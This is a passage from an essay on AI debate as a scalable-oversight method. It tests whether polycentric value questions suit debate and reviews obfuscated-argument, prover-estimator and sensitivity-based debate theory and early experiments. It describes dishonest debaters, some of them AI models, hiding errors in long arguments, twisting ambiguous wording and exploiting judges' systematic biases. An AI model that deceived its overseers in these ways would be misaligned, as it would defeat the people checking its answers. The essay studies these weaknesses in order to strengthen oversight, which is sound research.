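American judges took on prisons and school systems because people sued, but the designers of AI debate can choose its questions and consider beforehand whether each one is suited to argument. The proposed uses already go well beyond questions of fact. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains the method with the example of a business owner who asks two models for competing growth strategies, has them debate the merits, and picks the plan with the more compelling case. BlueDot defends the use of a non-expert judge by comparing it to a jury, whose members we trust to reach a verdict without training in law or forensics. But a jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime, which is a different kind of question from how a business should grow.

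### Three separate difficulties

People who doubt that debate can handle "value questions" may have any of three difficulties in mind. There may be a right answer that nobody can check, people may want different things, or the parts of the answer may depend on one another. Only the last difficulty makes a question polycentric.

The first difficulty can occur alone. Experts may never be sure whether Renoir painted the canvas, but nobody's values are at stake and no other decision depends on the answer.

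A couple choosing between two flats may disagree only about values. They know the rents and the train times exactly, but he cares more about money and she cares more about time. More evidence would not settle their disagreement, and they have only one choice to make.

The lessons in a school timetable depend on one another, but the whole staff want the same thing. Moving one class's chemistry lesson to Tuesday takes the laboratory from another class, which then needs a teacher who is busy at the only other free hour. Anybody can check a finished timetable for clashes in a few minutes, which removes most of the harm of this interdependence because nobody has to rely on arguments about separate lessons. The harm would return if the head teacher wanted the best possible timetable instead of one that works, since checking a single timetable doesn't show whether a better one exists.

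Confusing these difficulties leads to the wrong response, such as hiring more experts to settle the couple's choice or having the teachers vote on each lesson to produce a timetable.

### Five questions

Under Henderson's test, a problem is polycentric if a solver cannot settle each part before taking up the next. Nobody seems to have applied this test to AI debate in published work, so the classification below is an inference from the test and from the factors that survive Fuller's critics. The most useful of those factors is reversal, where the best answer to one part changes with different plausible answers to the others.

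| Question | Can anyone check the answer? | Do people disagree about values? | Do the parts depend on one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a passage says | Usually, against the text | Rarely | Slightly |
| Whether one described act of deception was wrong | No | Often | Little, unless the verdict sets a pattern |
| How a model's written principles should rank honesty, privacy and harm avoidance | Partly, by their results | Yes | Strongly |
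| Which research programmes a laboratory should fund | Partly, and years later | Sometimes | Strongly |
| Whether a government should slow AI development | Hardly | Yes | Strongly, on most views |

Suppose the judge has to say why a sailor in a short story sold his boat. One debater quotes a line about paying for his daughter's wedding, and the other quotes a line in which he swears never to go to sea again. The judge can weigh the two lines directly, and a different verdict would change almost nothing else. How much each line counts can depend on the rest of the story. If the narrator is a liar, his remark about the wedding counts for less, and so does everything else he tells us. But in most stories the answer would stay the same under any plausible view of the narrator.

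Suppose Ruth tells her brother she has sold their late father's watch. She has really hidden it, because he would pawn it and gamble the money away. A debater could argue that the brother had a right to know, or that Ruth could simply have refused to discuss the watch. These points affect one another, since the lie is harder to excuse if a refusal would have worked. But the judge gives only one verdict and can hear all the points first.

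People with different values may even agree on the verdict in a concrete case, though their reasons conflict. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One person might condemn Ruth because lying is wrong, and another because her brother is sure to find out.

Ruth's case stays separate from other cases only as long as nobody generalises from it. AI debate is partly a training method, and a model that learns from one verdict will also answer similar questions differently. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to legal precedent largely for this reason. If the judges excuse Ruth, the model may become readier to tell protective lies to patients or customers. Deciding what a model should learn from thousands of such cases is therefore a larger problem, similar to Fuller's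 railway, where a ruling on one crossing was in effect a ruling on the whole line.

Developers also try to settle such matters in writing, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification. Suppose two debaters argue over how such a document should rank honesty, privacy and harm avoidance for a model that answers the phone at a psychiatric clinic. A man calls to ask whether his wife is a patient. If she is, the model should refuse to say, because her privacy matters more than his curiosity. If she has never been there, a truthful "no" seems harmless. Separate debates about the two cases would probably reach these verdicts, but together they make a bad policy, because any caller who meets a refusal can infer that his wife is a patient. Refusing protects patients only if the model also refuses to answer about everyone else.

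The best reply about a woman who has never visited the clinic therefore depends on the reply the model gives about women who have. Changing how the model ranks its values affects all the replies. If privacy came above honesty, the model could say "no" every time, but then a truthful "no" would reassure nobody. An exception for emergencies, meant to avoid harm, would give every curious caller a reason to invent an emergency. Debaters could still argue separately about what patients expect, or whether a particular phrase reveals anything, but they can't settle the policy one reply at a time.

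Arguing about the principles two at a time is no safer. One debate might put honesty above privacy because the debaters had a trivial secret in mind. Another might put privacy above harm avoidance because the harm was slight. A third might put harm avoidance above honesty because a violent man was looking for his wife. Each verdict is reasonable, but no single ranking fits all three. Three principles have only six possible rankings, so the judge could compare complete rankings instead. But if a document could rank the principles differently for each of twenty kinds of situation, there would be more than 3,600 trillion possible versions.

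Caputo's 2024 paper offers a way round part of this. He argues that people who vote for a principle such as "good for humanity" have not yet agreed on much, because a principle gets its content from cases. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but leaves bicycles and ambulances to be decided later. Caputo proposes that a language model generate example applications of a principle, and that the person who endorsed it mark the ones that fit. This turns a question about ranking into many questions like Ruth's, which are much easier to argue about. As in the clinic example, somebody would still have to compare the answers with one another. Caputo accepts that questions of structure and hierarchy among rules would remain, and how to rank three principles is one of them.

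The choice between research programmes can go wrong in the same way even when everybody wants the same result. Suppose a laboratory can fund two of three programmes and wants at least one to succeed. Programmes A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and programme C has a 40 per cent chance. But A and B rest on the same untested assumption, so they will succeed or fail together, while C is independent of both. Debates comparing the programmes in pairs would correctly find that A and B are each more promising than C. The laboratory would then fund A and B and have a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, whereas funding A and C would give it a 70 per cent chance.

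Debaters could usefully argue about the 50 per cent figure, each programme's costs and whether its earlier results were sound. They could not settle separately whether B deserves the money, because that depends on whether A gets it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists steering a body of research among the important tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Part of this task is judging whether the research is broad enough, which nobody can do by looking at one programme. The laboratory can at least move money in next year's budget, although a programme that received nothing will produce no evidence that it should have been funded.

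Whether a government should slow AI development is a yes-or-no question, but "slow" could mean a licence for the largest training runs, a tax on computing power, or a pause until some condition is met. A licence might concern only a few companies, while a tax on computing power would also affect film studios and hospitals. As with Fuller's aluminium price, nobody can list the affected parties until the measure is known. Debaters could argue separately about how fast some capability has grown, or whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. But the value of slowing down depends on whether other countries would do the same, which depends partly on what the government offers them. It also depends on whether researchers would use the extra time well, which depends on whether anyone funds their work.

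Some people would deny that these connections matter. Someone who thinks continuing at full speed will probably kill everyone may say that no plausible way of settling the other parts could justify it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may be just as sure that slowing down is wrong. If either is correct, the yes-or-no question passes the reversal test and the judge can settle it first. People may therefore disagree about whether the question is polycentric for the same reason they disagree about the answer. But even someone sure that we should slow down would still have to choose how, and that choice is polycentric.

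### Why one debate plan leaves out value judgements

Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2026 paper had already worked out in some detail how a company might rely on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined a safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. They called theirs a sketch because some of the techniques it needs don't exist yet.

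The sketch describes a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy advises the developers and can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The developers use debate to train the model to be honest, before and during this use. Buhl and colleagues limit the model's work to "conceptual and empirical questions related to AI R&D" and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

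They restrict the questions because they expect people to have less systematic bias on those that remain. Judges' random mistakes should roughly cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a systematic bias. The restriction also supports their claim that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They do not think it solves the problem of bias. They expect moral and emotional bias to be less common in AI research, but they still expect faults of reasoning, and they count good human judgement among the most challenging parts of the case.

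This reason is unrelated to interdependence, and excluding value judgements would not exclude the same questions as excluding polycentric ones. It would rule out the question about Ruth, which an ordinary argument can handle. It would leave in the choice between research programmes, at least when the laboratory's aims are settled, and Buhl and colleagues expect the advisory copy to help developers prioritise research directions. One of their sample questions is about the right rule for storing context in a system that operates a computer. The best rule may depend on the system's other design choices, just as the best size for a car's fuel tank depends on the rest of the car's design, even though the question sounds purely technical.

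So the exclusion is weak evidence that debate fails on polycentric questions. It shows that people who favour debate distrust its judges on moral questions. Their other precautions may address interdependence better than the exclusion does. A poor choice of research direction wastes some weeks of work, and the developers can change it, but a poor rule for the clinic could put patients at risk before anybody noticed.

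### Moral deliberation and human error

UK AISI also published the sketch as an online post, and several readers questioned its reliance on good human judgement. Wei Dai, who had written an essay on how people do philosophy, worried that debate would ask judges, or the models that imitate them, kinds of question they had never considered. Such a judge might answer in confusion or need a long time to think philosophically. Dai added that philosophy is path-dependent, because people who accept a bad argument are hard to talk out of it, and whole schools of philosophers have stayed confidently opposed to one another. He hoped that humanity makes progress in the end, but doubted that this fragile process could withstand much outside pressure.

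We would expect path dependence if philosophical views are interdependent. Someone who has accepted that only consequences matter will judge the next argument, perhaps about promises, by that view, and someone who began with promises will judge consequences differently. Each may reach a position that no single argument can improve, just as a person improving the division of the four paintings one exchange at a time got stuck at 26. Dai did not put it this way, and philosophers may be stubborn for simpler reasons.

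Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the sketch and the original debate paper, broadly shared the concern but was more optimistic. He compared formal theories in philosophy to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works in a large range of cases. Dai replied that people can see such theories fail on some questions but can't formally describe where they are right. Irving answered that people have some idea of a theory's limits because they know where they have tested it. He suggested that even if debaters couldn't convey a better theory to the judge, they might show that a question lies beyond the limits of the current one, and the system could then decline to answer. He acknowledged that this is only acceptable if people don't suffer for lacking the better theory.

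Declining to answer the question about slowing AI has a drawback, though it seems sensible. If the judge gives no answer, the government still has a policy, because doing nothing lets development continue at its current speed. The same is true of the clinic, which still has to handle incoming calls in some way.

Another commenter separated questions that have a right answer which is hard to find from questions that have none, where people can only deliberate and discover what they want. The commenter put ethics in the second group and agreed that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could lose most of the value of the future, but thought this was a separate problem from making debate work. That is fair if developers keep ethical questions out of debate. If they train a model on verdicts about lies and privacy, those verdicts become a rather hurried form of moral deliberation.

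A further objection concerned forecasts. One reader expected that the most important questions would require predicting a policy's effect on the world and judging whether that effect was good or bad. The reader's examples were releasing the next AI system and adopting a new form of governance. Predicting these effects would mean simulating a world that includes the AI system itself, and the reader could not see how debate would come close to proving such an answer. Debate can be useful without proof, since courts also act on probabilities. But the objection applies directly to the question about slowing AI, and it would apply even if everyone shared the same values.

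Irving (2025) addresses judges' mistakes in a separate post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. He then lets the opponent overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share, so a debater can win only with an argument that still succeeds after the changes. One difficulty, as he points out, is that the debaters choose which questions reach the judge. People might be wrong about one ordinary question in a hundred, but a debate might consist almost entirely of those questions.

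Dai asked how anyone would measure the share when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving suggested giving larger and more expert teams more time and seeing how often they disagreed with the ordinary judges. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise the allowance until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, though he admitted this option "isn't amazing". Larger teams are a good check on what a passage says but a poorer one on the clinic's rules, because a team that discusses one reply at a time will make the same mistake as a single judge, even if it takes more care.

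By 2026 members of the same team saw problems with debate even in research, the domain the sketch had kept. Methods such as debate, as UK AISI describes them, are meant to reduce hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller problems will still need difficult judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on shared assumptions.

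Their example is a set of ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the reasons are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on a single assumption and mislead only when it is wrong, the chance is 20 per cent. A judge could therefore assess each paper correctly and still be far too confident in the ten taken together.

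This is close to polycentricity but not identical, because nobody chooses what the papers show the way a judge chooses who gets each painting. But how much weight one paper deserves depends on the others, so separate debates about each would mislead in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues say this makes existing methods unsuitable for judging a model's overall safety. They do not conclude that debate is useless, and they still expect breaking up a task to help wherever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

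### Fairness and accuracy without litigants

AI debaters, unlike litigants, have no rights at stake, so if Fuller's concern for fairness carries over, it must protect somebody else. The original holiday example has nobody to protect, because the person who will go to Alaska or Bali also judges the debate. The concern would apply when the answer binds other people, such as the clinic's patients, the researchers whose programme loses its money, or everybody who lives under a government's AI policy.

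There is a good case that only the accuracy reading of Fuller's objection applies to AI debate. On the fairness reading, he objected that polycentric problems make a guaranteed hearing meaningless, but AI debate never guaranteed the affected people a hearing. A debate can produce advice, and people can demand a hearing from whoever acts on it. A minister who reads a debate about AI policy still has to consult the public, as she would after reading a consultant's report. The patients' complaint doesn't depend on polycentricity either, since they would have the same complaint if a developer settled a very simple question without them.

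This works better for the minister than for a model in training. When developers reward a model according to the judges' verdicts, those verdicts shape its behaviour without anyone separately deciding to adopt the answers. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) complain that developers' choices of principles are often opaque and lack sufficient public input. Public consultation does not fully solve this. Caputo (2024) criticises Anthropic's Collective Constitution, which took its principles from a public consultation, for selecting them by majority vote even when substantial minorities disagreed.

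Polycentricity makes this harder to fix. Developers could invite patients and their families to comment on the clinic's rules. But if somebody then adds the exception for emergencies, it gives ambulance crews a new interest in the rules, and nobody has consulted them. So part of the fairness reading still applies to AI debate, because people outside the debate, though not the debaters, have a claim against the developers who use its results.

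Value questions may have no right answer, but the accuracy reading still applies to them as far as an answer can defeat the aims that people brought to the question. The rule that compromises patients' privacy is bad by the standards of everybody who took part in making it, and a developer who cares about privacy will reject it without first settling the nature of ethics. In the same way, the division of the paintings was poor by the museums' own valuations. The accuracy reading can't be used to decide which aims people should have.

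A defender of debate can also argue that debaters are better placed than lawyers to expose this kind of mistake. A lawyer mentions a connection between two issues only if it helps the client, whereas Bob gains from any connection that defeats Alice's answer. If Alice proposes that the model refuse to discuss patients and answer truthfully about everyone else, Bob needs only to point out that each refusal identifies a patient. He has to do more when the parts interact more widely. He could not defeat the division of the paintings that is worth 26 by suggesting a single exchange, because every single exchange makes the division worse. He would have to propose exchanging both pairs at once, and the judge would have to compare the two complete divisions. That takes a minute with four paintings and far longer with several hundred whose values are also in dispute.

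## What interdependence does to AI debate in theory

A judge cannot check several hundred disputed figures, so a debate about that many paintings has to reach a verdict by checking very few figures. Debate theorists do this by decomposition, in which a debater breaks a large claim into smaller claims that together imply it, then breaks those up in the same way to form a tree. The debaters follow one branch down the tree, and the judge checks only the claim at the end of it.

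Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She must also state how many there are below 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, which is one too many, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits the upper half in the same way. After ten splits she has to defend the claim that a single number, perhaps 1,001, is prime. The judge finds that 7 divides it, and has tested one number instead of 1,024. If Alice had given the true total at the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

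Bob's job is harder than it looks, because he has to know which half contains the mistake. In this example he can find out by counting the primes himself, but much of the later theory deals with cases where he can't locate the mistake on his own.

### Forty paintings

Whether 1,001 is prime doesn't depend on whether 1,003 is, so the count is a unicentric problem. But the method can also work on polycentric problems. Suppose Alice defends the division worth 26 as the best in the four-painting example. Bob names the one worth 30, and the judge compares the totals. Each debater defends a complete division, whose total already includes the bonuses, so the value of A can't shift during the argument.

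Irving and colleagues make the same point with the example of choosing a holiday. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a two-move debate finds the best one under perfect play, because Alice, who goes first, loses unless she names it.

There are about 138 billion ways to divide 40 paintings equally between two museums. Suppose there is a bonus for every pair of paintings that ends up in the same museum. Each museum's 20 paintings make 190 pairs, so each division's total is the sum of 380 bonuses and 40 single values. If everyone agrees on the figures, comparing two divisions is still easy, because a spreadsheet can add up both totals instantly. A judge who distrusts the spreadsheet can have the debaters repeatedly split a disputed total in half, as with the primes, which takes at most nine steps. The bonuses make it much harder for the debaters to find the best division, but they hardly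 affect the judge's task.

Bob may fail to find a better division. A computer testing a million divisions a second would need about 38 hours to check them all, and with a hundred paintings it could not finish in any practical amount of time. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best division in every case. If Bob misses the best division, Alice can win with a worse one, so the debate gives the best answer that either debater can find.

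Now suppose nobody has agreed on the figures, so the judge must decide how large a bonus the Metropolitan gets from owning both the Cézanne and the Renoir. The right bonus is 1.0, and Alice says 1.1. Nobody could confidently call that wrong. But if she overstates all 380 bonuses in her division by 0.1, she adds 38 to its total, which may be more than enough to overtake Bob's. If Bob objects, the debaters can repeatedly split the sum in half, but every half is too high. They eventually reach a single bonus, and the judge has to choose between 1.0 and 1.1.

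The judge's own bias can have the same effect. If the judge overrates every bonus by the same amount, the errors cancel, because both divisions contain 380 bonuses. But suppose half the paintings are landscapes and half are portraits, and the judge overrates the bonus for any pair of the same kind by 0.1. A division that gives one museum all the landscapes has 380 such pairs, while an evenly mixed division has 180, so the first gets an undeserved lead of 20 points.

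### Obfuscated arguments

Alice's inflated bonuses are safe because each error is too small to notice. A single large error can be just as safe if nobody can find it. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they had people play the debaters.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials from the second half of 2019 in which two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. In one problem, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts, and the judge must decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

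Unstructured argument didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. The dishonest debater could dodge a question or pretend not to understand it. So the researchers made debaters state separate claims and pick one to argue about further. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later argument. In debates between people, a teammate can stand in for the copy.

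Dishonest debaters also often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. This trick matters most for polycentric problems. A lawyer who asks which museum values each painting more does the same thing, perhaps in good faith. Under the later rules, the judge also had to decide in each round which overall answer was better in light of the smaller answers, so an honest debater could attack the breakdown itself.

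Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported this remedy along with a problem they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater makes an argument with at least one wrong step among so many that a random check is unlikely to find a mistake. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is sound.

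Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might see through the argument in this case, since the proof behind the test is plainly easier than the search for factors.

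They also gave a general method for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that is as likely to be true as not, then asserts both that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and someone unsure of the claim can't tell which. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

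Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The honest arguments were not much easier to judge, and they also ran to dozens of steps. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of the claim at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Some of the claims also depended on one another. Suppose Alice's argument needs two claims to be true, and Bob knows only that they can't both be. If he gives each a probability of 50 per cent and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will calculate a 25 per cent chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by having debaters answer each question in light of the earlier answers, so that Bob could give the second claim a probability of zero if the first was true.

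They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Their evidence came from a few physics problems and a small group of debaters, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the hidden flaws. But some obvious replies don't solve the problem. For example, an experienced physicist may sense that an argument takes a suspicious approach, yet be unable to explain why to somebody who knows no physics.

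Interdependent problems are well suited to obfuscation because a fair comparison of two complete answers has to cover many connections, and a mistake in any of them could change the result. Obfuscation can also happen without interdependence, as the RSA-2048 example shows.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem avoided the problem by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version of debate in which the honest debater does little more computation than it would need to find the answer alone, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

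The opening example is a model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts would have to read every passage to be sure of a draft, and they can't do this for every draft a model produces in training. So Alice writes out the full reasoning behind her answer in steps a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

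The theory represents human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers any yes-or-no question and whose answers count as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a procedure can settle a question by consulting human judgement any number of times, a debate can settle it with a fixed number of human judgements, however many steps the procedure takes. The proof needs cross-examination to stop Alice from changing her answers about one step to suit another.

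People are less consistent than an oracle, so the paper also covers judges whose answers vary by chance. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

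The problem with the forty paintings recurs here, because Alice could misstate every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over a long procedure these errors could reverse the answer. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if all the probabilities move by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer moves by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of K, so debate saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The constants are also large. The printed protocol needs about twenty million judgements when K is 1, although theorists usually choose such constants for convenience.

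A more basic limit is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument. She can do this for the claim that a certain division is worth at least 600 points, by listing the 420 figures and her reasons for each. She may not be able to do it for the claim that no better division exists, because the full proof might be a list of 138 billion totals. Even when a model's own reasoning is short, the version a person could follow may be long, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it can easily be too long for the AI to produce at all. In such cases Alice has to go back to showing only part of the tree, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

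### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, is meant to keep the partial tree without letting Alice hide mistakes in it. Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the revised version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Despite the title, they claim only to mitigate the problem.

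Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
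5. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can answer directly.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates, or the judge's answer at the end, differ from Bob's last estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who loses points early can more than recover them when Bob contradicts himself or the judge corrects him.

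This changes what happens when neither debater can find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, only one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to point to the false one, and he will usually guess wrong. Now he can say that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true but that exactly one of them is false. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is badly off, and she can't, because whichever claim she picks is probably true and his 90 per cent was off by only ten points. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

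But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument by doubting every step a little. Alice can overcome this only if her argument doesn't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability and measure it with a number, ρ (rho). Suppose each smaller claim has at most a small chance p of being wrong. The breakdown is stable with ρ = 4 if the conclusion then has at most a 4p chance of being wrong.

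Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The claim holds unless at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires 99 claims to all be true, ρ is 99.

The condition holds whether the errors occur separately or all together, so it can handle the kind of dependence that concerned Bowkis and colleagues. In their example of ten papers, the conclusion fails only if all ten mislead. This means ρ = 1, so the chance of failure is at most the chance that a given paper misleads, which someone still has to estimate correctly.

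The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer all the smaller claims and her breakdown is stable, she can earn at least a known minimum reward on average by answering honestly, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. It also shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So if nearly all the questions have a stable breakdown that Alice can handle, and she settles in training on the strategy that earns her most when Bob responds as well as he can, she ends up answering nearly all of them correctly.

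The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a particular debate can still go wrong. The computation Bob needs also grows very fast with the number of smaller claims in each round. The formula includes a factor of 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few. The proof that a good enough Bob exists relies on a construction that would need the true answers, so developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find him.

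If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, since the rules give no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. But when a judge faces a polycentric problem, the best division could lose because its lead depends on too many figures that are sensitive to small errors.

### Charging for sensitivity

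*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her breakdown is too sensitive to a few errors. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that claim.

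Bob no longer has to know or guess where the mistake is. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of 99 papers support some method, when in fact fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it must then be misdescribed, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If she instead claims a majority of 50 to 49, a single misdescribed paper could overturn it, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

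If the tree has three levels like this, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running about 300 debates would raise that chance to 99%, while the full tree would have 970,299 end points. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better if people only answer questions put to them. The number of human judgements must grow in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the tree. They say that further progress would need a different assumption about how debates use human judgement. They think borrowing the strongest methods from mathematics is implausible, because it would require reading the "code" behind a person's judgement.

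This result shows that in the forty-painting case, the chance of finding a false claim at random depends on the size of the lead compared with the errors, not on the strength of the connections between the paintings. Suppose Alice claims that her division leads Bob's by 19 points. Her argument consists of 380 claims that particular bonuses are as high as she says, and each false claim would reduce her lead by 0.1. If she really has no lead, at least 190 of the claims are false, and a random pick finds a false one at least half the time. If she claims a lead of only 0.4, four false claims are enough to erase it, and a random pick might find one only once in 95 tries. Even when the lead is large and Bob finds a false claim on his first try, the judge still has to see that a bonus of 1.1 should have been 1.0.

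Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that with all-powerful debaters the judge needs to read very little of the debate. For a calculation with a million logical steps, Alice writes down the result of each step, Bob gives the location of a wrong one, and the judge reads about 23 bits. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the two debaters with a single AI that proves its answer in *How to Avoid Debate*. Li and colleagues report that this works if the calculation can tolerate a small share of wrong human answers, or if human judgement has a special algebraic structure.

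### The rule for combining the pieces

These results answer much of the third step in Fuller's argument, that no separate issue stays fixed while the parties argue about it. A complete answer does stay fixed, and the debaters do the searching that a judge could not. They can also partly deal with a changing list of affected parties. Once Alice names a price for aluminium, Bob can bring up anyone it would affect. The debaters build the tree as they argue, so nobody has to list these people in advance. This may make the answer more accurate, but it gives the people affected no say in it.

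But each theorem assumes a rule for combining the smaller answers into the larger one. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule before the debate starts. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge and both debaters know exactly which function they are computing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the wider field as assuming that our true preferences are a function that is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI.

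Some polycentric problems do have such a rule. For the paintings with agreed values, the rule is to add the values. For the laboratory that wants at least one of its research programmes to succeed, the rule is to compare the chances of that under two complete choices. The debaters may dispute the estimates behind those chances, but they know how the judge will use them.

Suppose Alice wants the clinic's model to tell callers nothing about anyone, and Bob wants it to answer callers who know a password the patient has chosen. Under Alice's policy, a mother searching for her missing daughter learns nothing, while under Bob's, a violent husband who has found the password learns where his wife is. The debaters can usefully argue about how often each will happen, and a protocol like Li's might handle that part well. But there is no agreed rule for how many cases of the first kind outweigh one of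 the second.

Alice could propose a figure and Bob could dispute it in a new debate, but the judge would need some basis for choosing between their figures. The natural way to test a figure is to see which policies it would favour, which means weighing the complete policies after all. Fuller thought that parties need both a principle to argue from and an issue to argue about. Decomposition can give them the issue, but it assumes they already have the principle.

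The judge could simply state which complete policy is better, and the theorems allow this because they count the judge's answers as correct. But decomposition then contributes nothing to the hardest part of the question, and the theorems guarantee only that the debate will return whatever the judge already thinks. If the judge undervalues patients who are afraid, the winning policy will undervalue them too.

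The judge's preferences may also fail to form a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers Bob's password policy to Alice's silence, deciding case by case to the password, and silence to deciding case by case. Each preference may seem reasonable when the judge sees only the two policies being compared. Alice would then lose whichever policy she opened with, if they used the two-move debate that was supposed to find the best holiday.

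## What experiments on AI debate have tested

Most experiments on AI debate have tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge pick an answer that the researchers already know to be right. None seems to have checked whether judges have circular preferences, which would make the holiday debate fail.

### Questions with an answer key

The early experiments made the judge weaker than the debaters by letting only the debaters read a text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, keeping only the questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The judge chose between the right answer and the best of the wrong ones. Two language models read the story and argued for one answer each over three rounds. The judge could not see the story, but a tool confirmed whether the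 debaters' quotations came from it. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers and was wrong half the time.

Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 60 per cent with neither a debate nor an adviser. AI judges scored 76, 54 and 48 per cent in the same conditions. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. These results support the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when a line in a story refutes the lie.

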